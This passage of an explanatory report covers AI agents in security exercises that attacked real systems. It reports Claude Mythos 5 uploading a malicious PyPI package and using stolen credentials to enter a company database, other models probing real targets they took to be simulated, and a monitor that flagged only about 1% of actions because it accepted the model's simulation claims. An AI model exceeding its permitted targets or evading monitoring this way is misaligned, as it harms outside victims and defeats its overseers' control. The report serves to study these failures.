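The most serious run lasted 1,881 actions. Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet at about action 30, and by action 69 it had decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. It spent most of the run trying to get the accounts it needed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The harm was coherent because these steps served one goal, although that goal was to complete the assigned exercise.

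Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, but one mistaken belief doesn't fully explain its behavior. When Anthropic showed each tool result on its own to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognized evidence that the systems were real only about 1% of the time. It therefore made similar misjudgments again and again, and all of them favored continuing.

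The belief may not have controlled the model's actions either. In reruns from action 67, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the exercise in about 45%, as before. Only an explicit statement that a server was on the public internet stopped the planned upload in every rerun, and in 22% of those reruns the model looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

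The run by an unnamed internal research model is better described as the competent pursuit of a mistaken belief. After its target shut down at 24 hours, the model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a replica. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of reruns. When researchers supplied only clear evidence that the internet was real, the model never attacked the real targets in reruns, but it always searched for other targets that might be simulated.

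Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because its name was nearly the same as the fictional company's and it was reachable from the exercise network. The next table shows how changes to the three runs affected the models' behavior.

| Model | Change before the rerun | Reruns that stopped or left the real target alone |
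|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Reminder of the permitted targets, just before the next action | 90% |
| Mythos 5 | Same reminder, three turns earlier | 40% |
| Internal research model | None, after it saw a real company's name | 5.5% within ten actions |
| Internal research model | Statement in its reasoning that the company was real | 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 31% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the company's system forbidding access | 77% |
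| Opus 4.7 | Note from the operator forbidding access | 100% |

The internal model did stop in the original run, but the reruns suggest that this was lucky. If every ten actions gave it a separate 5.5% chance of stopping, it would still have about a 6% chance of continuing for another 500 actions. If the same bias affected each decision, the model might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which of these cases is closer to the truth.

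Both accounts of how harm arises apply to these runs. A model that mistakes the internet for an exercise will see scanning machines and trying passwords as ordinary moves, so a misjudgment about the setting can turn hundreds of competent actions into an attack. In the Mythos 5 run, though, the model kept to its misjudgment despite repeated evidence against it. The reminder results suggest that the model's own recent activity helped sustain the misjudgment, much as one error can lead to another. Anthropic warns that reruns from the middle of a run may exaggerate harmful behavior, because the model sees the harmful actions already in its history.

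The incidents are only indirect evidence about imitators, because developers had trained these systems well beyond imitation, and that training affected the behavior in question. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 on more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, including impossible tasks where the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. In simulated tests, that version averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

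### Why reported incidents cannot give a rate

Calculating a rate requires counting every harmful run and the runs in which the harm could have happened. Finding every harmful run is difficult even for a company with access to its own records. Anthropic's initial search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January 2026. A later search of 481 million transcripts found the known incidents and no others of similar severity, but Claude did most of the detailed review, and a model can overlook the same kind of reasoning it produces. One of the company's monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run because it treated the model's claims about a simulation as true. When the monitor wasn't shown the model's reasoning, it flagged about half.

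The rate can change enormously depending on which runs are counted in the denominator. Seven runs among 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million, but most of those transcripts probably offered no comparable opportunity. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. That figure isn't a reliable general rate either, because an automated tester was trying to provoke such behavior and nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in normal use.

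Public reports are even more selective, because a deleted database has an obvious victim and a clear moment of loss, while thousands of slightly careless payments might never attract attention. Counting news stories would therefore exaggerate the share of harm that comes from single dramatic acts, even if every story were accurate.
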